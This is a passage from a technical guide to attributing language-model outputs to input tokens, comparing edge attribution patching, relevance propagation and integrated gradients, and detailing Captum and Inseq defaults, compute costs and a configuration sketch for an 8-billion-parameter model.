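$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

The method takes the gradient at v's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes compute the activations, and one backward pass computes every gradient. This is gradient × input with a corrupted prompt as the baseline and internal activations in place of embeddings. The approximation is more likely to be accurate here than with a zero baseline, because the two prompts often differ by only one word.

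EAP can still fail if the loss is flat at the clean prompt. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit a model's knowledge, argues that this often yields "broken" circuits that lack important intermediate parts. The problem is most obvious when the loss L is the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the clean model's. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the clean prompt, so EAP gives every connection a score of zero.

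Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed EAP-IG, which replaces EAP's single gradient with the average of the gradients at m points between the corrupted and clean embeddings. They used m = 5. The last point is the clean prompt, so the method needs six forward and five backward passes. At an estimated 2P FLOPs per token for each pass, that is 3.7 times as much arithmetic as EAP.

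Both methods were tested on six simple tasks with GPT-2 small by corrupting everything outside the selected circuit and checking whether the model still did the task. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On some tasks, circuits based on actual patching were better than either.

With only five gradients, the choice of which end point to include can change the result considerably. Hanna and colleagues use a right Riemann sum, which includes the clean prompt and leaves out the corrupted one, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a left Riemann sum, which does the reverse.

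EAP-IG lacks the completeness of IG, so its scores don't divide the change in output among the connections. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate along the path, but only the input embeddings are certain to do so. Adding up scores from different layers would also count the same effect repeatedly as it passes through the network. The scores are still useful for choosing which connections to test. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, EAP and EAP-IG also need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which is easy to write when the prompts differ only in "key" and "keys" but hard for a 1,000-token document.

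### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, until it reaches the embeddings. At a linear layer, it divides each output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to the terms they contributed to the sum. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for the nonlinear parts of transformers.

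It sounds quite different from a gradient method, but LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for a library that implements AttnLRP, shows that the two are closely related. Take an MLP that computes x₂ = W₁x₁, then x₃ = SiLU(x₂), then z = W₂x₃. Applying the rules from the output backwards gives

$$R=x_1\odot W_1^{\top}\left[\frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(x_2)}{x_2}\odot W_2^{\top}\,\frac{R_{\text{out}}}{z}\right]$$

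where ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and a tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. To explain one coordinate of z, the user sets its relevance to its own value and all others to zero. The last fraction is then 1 for that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. What remains is the input times a gradient, except that SiLU(x₂)/x₂ stands where ordinary backpropagation has the derivative of SiLU.

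The software therefore needs only one forward and one backward pass, with modified backward rules for activation functions, attention and normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same formulation for time-series forecasting models.

At x₂ = −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum and its derivative is zero, so ordinary backpropagation passes nothing through that neuron. The changed rule instead uses the ratio SiLU(x₂)/x₂, which is 0.22 at this point. This ratio is the average slope of SiLU between 0 and x₂, so for a single activation the rule is exactly IG with a zero baseline and needs no numerical integration.

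The rule for products has the same property. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that when two activations are multiplied, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. IG with a zero baseline also splits a product of two inputs equally.

AttnLRP only partly satisfies completeness. It divides up the output itself instead of the difference from a baseline, and biases absorb some of the relevance. The softmax rule does not preserve the total either. *A Close Look* justifies this by treating part of the softmax output as a bias, since the softmax gives every token an equal positive weight even when all the inputs are zero. AttnLRP's rules must also match the architecture, so a new type of layer may need new code, whereas IG works on any differentiable model without changes.

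### Exact totals from two runs

DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, does preserve the total. It runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the tokens to be explained. It then goes backwards once, replacing every derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input between the two runs:

$$\frac{h_1-h_0}{a_1-a_0}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad f'(a_1)$$

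Each slope accounts for the whole change in its operation's output, so the token scores add up exactly to the measured change in the answer's log-probability. In the sigmoid example, the secant slope is 0.0662, the same as IG's average gradient.

The method also handles saturation in the final softmax. Suppose there are only two tokens and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.001 to 0.999. At the real prompt, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.001. DeltaTrace's formula gives 0.5, which is also the average slope along the straight path between the two sets of logits.

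Exact totals do not guarantee the same division as IG. Take F = x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs moving from 0 to 1, and suppose that the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| IG | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| AttnLRP and DeltaTrace | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

AttnLRP and DeltaTrace split each multiplication equally, so x₃ gets half. If the network multiplied x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ would get half instead, although the function would be the same. IG and gradient × input depend only on the function, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Methods with local rules give up this property but need only a single backward pass.

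Liang and colleagues tested each method on Qwen3-8B and measured how much of the annotated evidence it ranked near the top. For HotpotQA, the figure is the percentage of questions for which the method found all the supporting facts. FlashTrace is Pan and colleagues' method for long answers.

| Task | DeltaTrace | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two numbers in a long text | 67.2 | 21.5 | 46.3 |
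| Find eight numbers in a long text | 13.6 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Follow variable assignments, average | 87.8 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Answer HotpotQA questions | 85.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 |

DeltaTrace also did best on most deletion tests, but these tests favoured it. They replaced tokens with end-of-sequence tokens and measured the change in the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the same change that DeltaTrace divides among the tokens. The evidence tests in the table are more independent of its method. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took an average of 0.71 seconds with peak memory of 18.8 GB, and FlashTrace took 0.76 seconds with 21.5 GB. The comparison left out IG, which would have been the most informative method to include because it explains the same change in output.

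### Long answers and reasoning

FlashTrace avoids a separate run for every output token by exploiting a property of attention. An attention head's output at position i is a weighted sum of vectors $v_j$ from the tokens it reads, with weights $a_{ij}$. For a span of output positions, the weights can be added first:

$$\sum_{i\in\text{span}}\sum_j a_{ij}v_j=\sum_j v_j\sum_{i\in\text{span}}a_{ij}$$

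The software therefore computes each $v_j$ once, however long the span. It scores each contribution by how much the summed output vector would shrink if that contribution were removed. Each round takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The scores cannot be negative, so they don't show which tokens made the answer less likely. Their total also has no fixed relation to the change in log-probability.

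Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods. Gradient methods can also achieve much of this kind of saving by using a summed target. For a 5,000-token answer to the 1,000-token prompt, 50-step IG takes about 2,900 times fewer FLOPs with a summed target than with a separate run for each output token. Comparing a new method with token-by-token IG therefore exaggerates its advantage for users who only want to explain the answer as a whole.

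FlashTrace also helps trace an answer back to the prompt when the model reasons first, which a faster gradient alone would not do. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, AttnLRP assigned most of the relevance for the final answer to the reasoning, and the share of important prompt tokens it found fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent. FlashTrace repeats the attribution with the important reasoning tokens as the new target to trace their influence back to the prompt. Gradient methods could do the same by weighting each output token's log-probability and differentiating the weighted sum, which still takes one backward pass per gradient.

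To produce separate scores for each output token, a method can build one table of influences between tokens and reuse it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that process images and text. Explaining all the generated tokens instead of one span raised the method's median running time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

Some work on long outputs still uses IG. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses it to measure how much each reasoning token influenced the final answer, then combines the scores by segment to find the parts worth learning from. Only the final answer needs explaining, so the number of targets does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

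### Direct comparisons with integrated gradients

Huang and Chan compared gradient × input with IG in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a January 2026 study. On film reviews, gradient × input took 0.63 seconds per text with Llama-3.1 8B and 0.80 with Mistral 7B, while IG took 6.45 and 9.05 seconds. IG used 16 steps but ran them in batches of eight, which may explain why it took only 10 to 11 times as long.

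To measure accuracy, they randomly removed tokens with probabilities based on their scores, while keeping the expected number of remaining tokens the same for every method. Sufficiency is high if the top-ranked tokens alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them changes it. The averages over five datasets were:

| Model | Test | IG | Gradient × input | Random scores |
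|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Sufficiency | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | Sufficiency | 0.458 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Sufficiency | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.377 |

Across all models, datasets and tests, IG scored higher in 15 of 30 comparisons. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it did better on both sets of film reviews and worse on both text-generation datasets, but the smaller models didn't show this pattern. In a separate test that deleted or restored tokens in order of importance, gradient × input did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

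These results give a user little reason to run 16 steps of IG, but they are weak evidence about IG in general. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, the completeness gap took about 500 steps to level off on the same two smaller models, though with a different baseline. The comprehensiveness test is also poor at separating good scores from bad ones, since random scores matched or beat both methods on two of the three models. Huang and Chan were also promoting their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and took 0.32 seconds on Llama.

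Liu and colleagues, who developed Jacobian Scopes, are more critical of IG. Their simplest method scores each token by the length of the gradient at the real input. In an example with LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", while IG with 20 steps gave far more weight to the earliest tokens. In another example, one forward pass took 0.069 seconds and one backward pass took 0.027 seconds on an RTX A4000.

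A single example is weak evidence, but gradient × input also did better than IG overall in their larger benchmark. When they replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros, gradient × input was clearly better in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. IG was clearly better in one, translation with Gemma-3 4B, and the two were nearly equal in the other five. The best of their own methods beat both in 10 of the 12, by margins that were statistically significant but often small.

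The setup left out two of IG's main advantages. IG can work around flat gradients caused by the final softmax, but the target was a logit, which comes before the softmax, and scoring tokens by Euclidean length lost completeness. Twenty evenly spaced steps may also have been too few near the baseline. Still, the benchmark shows that IG as people often run it can rank tokens worse than a method that computes one twentieth as many gradients.

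The results in *GrAInS* favoured IG, but the comparison did not include gradient × input. Its single-gradient method used the gradient without multiplying it by the embedding, so the results are weak evidence about how IG compares with gradient × input.

### What a user of the shortcut gives up

Ranking tests miss some of the damage that saturation can do. Suppose a 100-token answer contains 90 tokens with a probability of 0.999 and 10 with a probability of 0.5. The softmax factor for each token is one minus its probability, so the factors add up to 0.09 for the 90 high-probability tokens and 5 for the other 10. If the gradients are otherwise similar in size, about 98 percent of a one-gradient explanation of the whole answer comes from those 10 tokens, and the evidence that gave the other 90 their high probabilities barely appears.

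IG also covers the part of the path before the model's confidence becomes high, so it attributes importance to that evidence. Using logits as the target instead removes the factor without any extra passes. However, a logit can rise without making its token more probable, because the other logits may rise too. The difference between the logits of two competing tokens avoids this problem, but the user must know which alternative token to compare. None of these targets removes saturation inside the layers.

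Without completeness, the scores can't be read as amounts of log-probability. With accurate IG scores, a user can say that one paragraph contributed 2 of the total increase of 3 in the answer's log-probability over the baseline. Gradient × input scores don't support such a statement, because they may add up to 0.0007 or to three times the true change.

Some projects need neither units nor an accurate explanation of any single prompt. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used gradient × input to compare 239 language models by which words they relied on in 1,200 multiple-choice questions, partly because the method takes a single forward and backward pass. Each answer option was a separate target, so the comparison required over a million gradients, and 50-step IG would have required over 50 million. The resulting profiles were 87 percent accurate at predicting whether two models were related,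 compared with 82 percent for the best alternative.

Other projects can compare gradient × input with IG on a sample of prompts to see whether it is good enough. In the 8-billion-parameter example with a summed target, 500-step IG on 100 prompts takes about three hours on one A100 at 50 percent utilisation. If gradient × input selects nearly the same top tokens on those prompts, the project can use it for another 10,000, which would take about 40 minutes instead of the 13 days IG would need.

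## What Captum, Inseq and other toolkits compute by default

Captum's wrapper for language models always computes the full table with separate runs, even if the user only wants the total for the whole answer. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the run would probably fail early, because by default Captum processes all 50 steps for an output token at once, which takes about 250 GB of memory.

The latest release of Captum is 0.9.0, dated 17 April 2026 in *captum*, piwheels' list of the library's versions. Captum's documentation and source code list the same defaults for IG. The published source code of the language-model wrapper is older than its documentation, which no longer includes one of the arguments, so some details of the wrapper may differ in 0.9.0.

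### Captum's integrated gradients function

Captum uses 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature unless the user chooses otherwise. The alternatives are the left, right, midpoint and trapezoid rules. The function does the following:

1. It looks up the positions and weights for the chosen rule.
2. It makes one copy of the input for each position, moves each copy to its place on the path and stacks the copies into a batch.
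3. It runs the batch forwards and backwards through the model.
4. It multiplies each gradient by its weight, adds the results and multiplies the sum by the difference between input and baseline.

The `internal_batch_size` setting splits the stack into smaller batches, which Captum runs one after another. The setting limits the number of examples multiplied by the number of steps, so with four prompts and a setting of 8, each batch holds only two steps per prompt. With a single prompt, the setting is the number of steps run at once.

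Captum uses PyTorch to compute gradients only with respect to the points on the path, not the weights. Freezing the weights still saves memory.

Captum's public function doesn't let users choose individual step positions, as they would need to for uneven spacing. An internal function, `_attribute`, does accept a list of positions and weights, but internal functions can change without notice. Captum also starts over each time a user increases the number of steps, so the right Riemann sum loses its advantage of reusing old points. Gauss–Legendre therefore takes no more gradients than any other rule.

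The completeness gap is optional. With `return_convergence_delta=True`, Captum computes it from two extra forward passes and returns it with the scores.

The introductory example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* doesn't show whether the default 50 steps are enough for a language model. It gives gaps of only 0.0000002 and 0.0000005, but it uses a small ReLU network with zero biases in the first layer and a baseline of zero. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and a single step would have been just as accurate.

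### From token numbers to embeddings

A language model takes integer token IDs as input, and values between two IDs have no meaning, so for text Captum uses a variant called `LayerIntegratedGradients`. It first runs the forward function on the real input and on the baseline, recording the embedding layer's output each time. At every step, it then replaces the embedding layer's output with a point on the line between the two recorded outputs.

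`LLMGradientAttribution` wraps this function for text generation. If the user supplies no answer, the model generates an answer of up to 25 tokens. Captum then runs a complete IG calculation for each output token, with that token's log-probability as the target. Each calculation processes the prompt and all earlier output tokens again, without a cache. The model computes logits for every position, but the wrapper keeps only those at the last one.

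The appended output tokens are the same in the baseline and real runs, so they don't change along the integration path and their scores are zero. The wrapper removes them and returns scores for the prompt only.

Finally, the wrapper sums over the coordinates of each token's embedding to get one score per token, then sums the rows to get a score for the whole answer. This score matches the one for a summed target, but computing it this way takes about 95 times as much arithmetic in the 8-billion-parameter example.

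### A baseline of exclamation marks

In Captum, the class that prepares the prompt creates the default baseline by replacing every token with token 0, rather than using a zero vector. The documentation describes token 0 as "commonly used for unknown token", which is true of Llama 2. In the vocabularies of GPT-2 and Llama 3, however, token 0 is an exclamation mark, so the default scores compare the prompt with a row of exclamation marks.

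The integration can be perfectly accurate with this baseline, so the completeness gap can be zero even though the baseline is a poor choice. The user has to set the `baselines` argument to a more suitable token.

When a user supplies the answer as a string, many tokenizers add a start-of-text marker. The wrapper's code then treats this marker as the first output token, runs 50 steps to explain it and includes it in the total, although the model never generated it. Captum's tutorial avoids this with the `skip_tokens` argument, but the current documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, no longer lists that argument for this function. Supplying the answer as a tensor of token IDs, without the marker, also avoids the problem.

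### The tutorial's 15-token answer

The tutorial on Captum's website prompts a Llama 2 model to complete a sentence about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. The text gives the model's size as 7 billion parameters, but the code loads the 13-billion-parameter version in 4-bit precision. The prompt has 18 tokens plus a start marker, and the answer, "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family", has 15 tokens, including the final full stop.

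The tutorial explains this 15-token answer by ablation and uses a shorter answer for IG. With default settings, running IG on the 15-token answer would take 750 forward passes (15 × 50) and as many backward passes. Captum would also evaluate the embedding layer 30 times, which adds at most 30 forward passes, or about 2 percent of the arithmetic.

The inputs grow from 19 tokens for the first output token to 33 for the last. Without the layer evaluations, the totals for the 13-billion-parameter model are:

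| Computation | Forward passes | Backward passes | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG through the wrapper | 750 | 750 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| IG with a summed target | 50 | 50 | 8.6 × 10¹³ |
| Ablation, full table | 19 | 0 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

For this short prompt, ablation needs about a sixtieth of the arithmetic that IG does to fill the table. An A100 at 50 percent utilisation would still finish the IG run in seconds, so a user who tries the tutorial gets little warning of what happens with longer text.

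Captum's separate wrapper for ablation and similar methods also has two time-saving options that its IG wrapper lacks. By default, it reuses the key-value cache from one output token to the next. Setting `forward_in_tokens=False` makes it process the prompt and answer together in a single pass, which is more efficient but may give slightly different logits, according to the documentation.

### Getting the convergence delta from the wrapper

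The wrapper passes any extra settings on to the IG function, so `n_steps` and `internal_batch_size` work as expected. Requesting the convergence delta causes an error in the published source code, because the IG function then returns both the scores and the delta, and the wrapper's next instruction only works on a single tensor.

A user can avoid the error by calling the wrapped function directly for one output token:

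```python
scores, delta = llm_attr.attr_method.attribute(
    inp.to_tensor().to(device),
    additional_forward_args=(inp, target_tokens, k),
    return_convergence_delta=True,
)
```

Here `inp` is the prepared prompt, `target_tokens` is a one-dimensional tensor of the answer's token IDs, and `k` is the position of the output token, counting from 0. The scores still have one entry per embedding coordinate, and they include the zeros for the `k` earlier output tokens.

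To check the whole table, the user has to repeat the call for every output token and look at each delta. The wrapper computes the softmax in the logits' number format, so with BF16 logits the delta also includes rounding errors.

### Inseq

Inseq is a PyTorch toolkit for models that generate text, including translation models. It uses Captum for integrated gradients. Inseq supplies the inputs, baselines, target and additional forward arguments, and users can set `n_steps`, `method` and `internal_batch_size` under their Captum names. Otherwise, Captum's defaults apply, including evaluating all steps in a single batch.

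Inseq also runs IG separately for each output token, so it needs as many passes as Captum's wrapper. It differs mainly in how it treats earlier output tokens. For a GPT-style model, Inseq moves the prompt and the output so far along the path as one sequence, so earlier output tokens also get scores. For a translation model with a separate encoder, it scores only the source text unless the user turns on `attribute_target`.

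The two libraries can therefore give different scores for the same prompt even if both compute every integral exactly. Inseq's version is the better choice for tracing how one part of an answer influenced another.

Inseq's default settings also make its scores harder to interpret as amounts. The default target is the token's probability instead of its log-probability. To get one score per token, Inseq takes the Euclidean length of the token's vector of scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is convenient for a heat map, but completeness is lost. A user can preserve completeness by choosing a log-probability target, summing the coordinates and turning off the rescaling.

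The GPT-2 example in Inseq's documentation uses 500 steps in batches of 50, so each output token takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, run in ten batches. This is practical for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The same settings on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 65 times as much computation for a text of the same length.

In 2024 Inseq's developers made it easier to use large models on consumer hardware, partly by supporting quantised weights. The activations stay the same size, so a user whose GPU has little memory still needs to set `internal_batch_size`, possibly to 1.

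### Alibi and Interpreto

Like Captum, Alibi defaults to 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature. Its default internal batch size is 100, while Captum sets no limit, but this makes no difference for a single input because all 50 steps fit in one batch.

Another reason Alibi is a poor choice for large text generators is that its integrated gradients function requires a TensorFlow model built with Keras (Seldon, *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*), whereas developers release most open-weight language models for PyTorch. The function also has no loop over output tokens, so the user would have to write one.

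Interpreto, a newer library for Hugging Face's transformer models, supports both classifiers and text generators and also processes its steps in batches. Its settings have different names from Captum's, so anyone comparing the two should set the number of steps, the baseline and the target explicitly in both.

| | Captum's wrapper | Inseq | Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and rule | 50, Gauss–Legendre | Same, through Captum | 50, Gauss–Legendre |
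| Steps run at once | All | All | Up to 100 |
| Default target | Log-probability | Probability | Set by the user's model |
| Earlier output tokens | Fixed, score zero | Move and get scores in GPT-style models | No generation loop |
| Score per token | Sum of coordinates | Euclidean length, rescaled | Left to the user |

### A configuration for an 8-billion-parameter model

Captum can use a summed target if the user bypasses the language-model wrapper and gives `LayerIntegratedGradients` a function that returns the log-probability of the whole answer. The following sketch assumes a Llama-style model from Hugging Face on an 80 GB GPU. `prompt` and `answer` are tensors of token IDs with one row each, and only `prompt` begins with a start token.

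```python
import torch
from captum.attr import LayerIntegratedGradients

model.eval().requires_grad_(False)
S, T = prompt.size(1), answer.size(1)

def answer_logprob(ids):
    ans = answer.expand(len(ids), -1)
    full = torch.cat([ids, ans], dim=1)
    out = model(full, use_cache=False, logits_to_keep=T + 1)
    logp = out.logits[:, :-1].float().log_softmax(-1)
    return logp.gather(-1, ans.unsqueeze(-1)).sum(dim=(1, 2))

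baseline = torch.full_like(prompt, tokenizer.eos_token_id)
baseline[:, 0] = prompt[:, 0]

lig = LayerIntegratedGradients(
    answer_logprob, model.get_input_embeddings())
scores, delta = lig.attribute(
    prompt, baselines=baseline, n_steps=64,
    method="gausslegendre", internal_batch_size=8,
    return_convergence_delta=True)
token_scores = scores.sum(-1)[0, :S]
```

The target function sums the log-probabilities of all the output tokens. The answer stays fixed along the integration path, as in Captum's wrapper. The function can instead sum over one sentence's tokens to explain only that sentence.

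For the baseline, the sketch replaces every prompt token except the start marker with an end-of-sequence token. This keeps the baseline the same length as the prompt and avoids the spike that normalisation can cause near a zero vector. It is still an odd text to compare with, and for some questions a real alternative prompt of the same length would be better.

Freezing the weights and running eight steps at a time should keep total memory use to around 50 GB, provided the model uses memory-efficient attention. The weights take 16 GB, and each step needs 3 to 4 GB for activations. With `logits_to_keep`, the model computes logits for only the last 101 positions of the 1,100-token sequence. On a 24 GB card, an `internal_batch_size` of 1 is safer.

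**Steps and rule.** Gauss–Legendre with 64 steps is a starting point, not a recommendation for every prompt. The user should run the function again with 128 steps and compare the individual scores. If they still differ too much, the next runs use 256 and 512 steps. On one A100 at 50 percent utilisation, the times are:

| Runs completed | Total gradients | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 14 seconds |
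| 64 and 128 | 192 | 43 seconds |
| Up to 256 | 448 | 1.7 minutes |
| Up to 512 | 960 | 3.6 minutes |

A user who only needs the top tokens can stop once that list stops changing. If the user wants to read the scores as amounts of log-probability, a reasonable limit is for the absolute changes to sum to less than 5 percent of the total absolute score.

The convergence delta should be less than 5 percent of the change in the answer's log-probability. `answer_logprob(prompt) - answer_logprob(baseline)` gives that change and can be run without gradients. If the change is close to zero, it is better to compare the delta with the sum of the absolute token scores.

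BF16 is fast, but it can distort the gradients and limits how finely Captum can divide the path. Captum computes the points on the path in the same format as the embeddings. With 500 evenly spaced steps from a zero baseline, neighbouring points near the real input differ by 0.2 percent. That is smaller than the gap between adjacent BF16 values, so many coordinates round to the same value at both points. These errors may average out over many coordinates and steps, but extra steps stop helping at some point.

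Running everything in FP32 solves this, but an A100's peak speed in ordinary FP32 is 19.5 × 10¹² FLOPs per second, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed. At the same utilisation, the runs with 64 and 128 steps would take about 12 minutes instead of 43 seconds. Memory use also doubles, so the batch size should fall to about four. The switch is worthwhile only if a spot check shows that the gradients in the two formats disagree.

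A user who needs a separate row for each output token can go back to the wrapper, with a suitable baseline and `internal_batch_size=8`. In this example, 64 steps per output token would take about 23 minutes in BF16. Captum has no option to share forward passes between rows.

### Gradient × activation in Captum

Captum's tutorial says that `LayerIntegratedGradients` is the only gradient method available for language models. The published source code of Captum accepts two others, one of which is `LayerGradientXActivation`. On the embedding layer, this is gradient × input. With the same function as before, it takes one forward and one backward pass:

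```python
from captum.attr import LayerGradientXActivation

gxa = LayerGradientXActivation(
    answer_logprob, model.get_input_embeddings())
quick = gxa.attribute(prompt).sum(-1)[0, :S]
```

The last line must remove the answer's scores, which are not zero here. This method multiplies the gradient by the embedding, as if the baseline were zero, whereas the IG configuration starts from end-of-sequence tokens. A difference between the two rankings may therefore come from the baseline instead of the missing steps. To use the same baseline for both methods, the user can set `multiply_by_inputs=False`, which returns the plain gradient, and multiply that gradient by the difference between the real and baseline embeddings.

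The fallback suits large jobs that need only a ranking, and a first look while someone is still choosing the prompt or the target. Using it through the language-model wrapper would take 100 forward and 100 backward passes for a 100-token answer, twice as many as 50-step IG with a summed target.

If the IG scores are still changing at 512 steps, switching to gradient × activation, which uses only one step, doesn't solve the problem. It is more useful to replace the tokens that either method ranks highest, one at a time, and measure the change in `answer_logprob`. Testing 20 tokens takes 21 forward passes, about as much arithmetic as 10 steps of IG.
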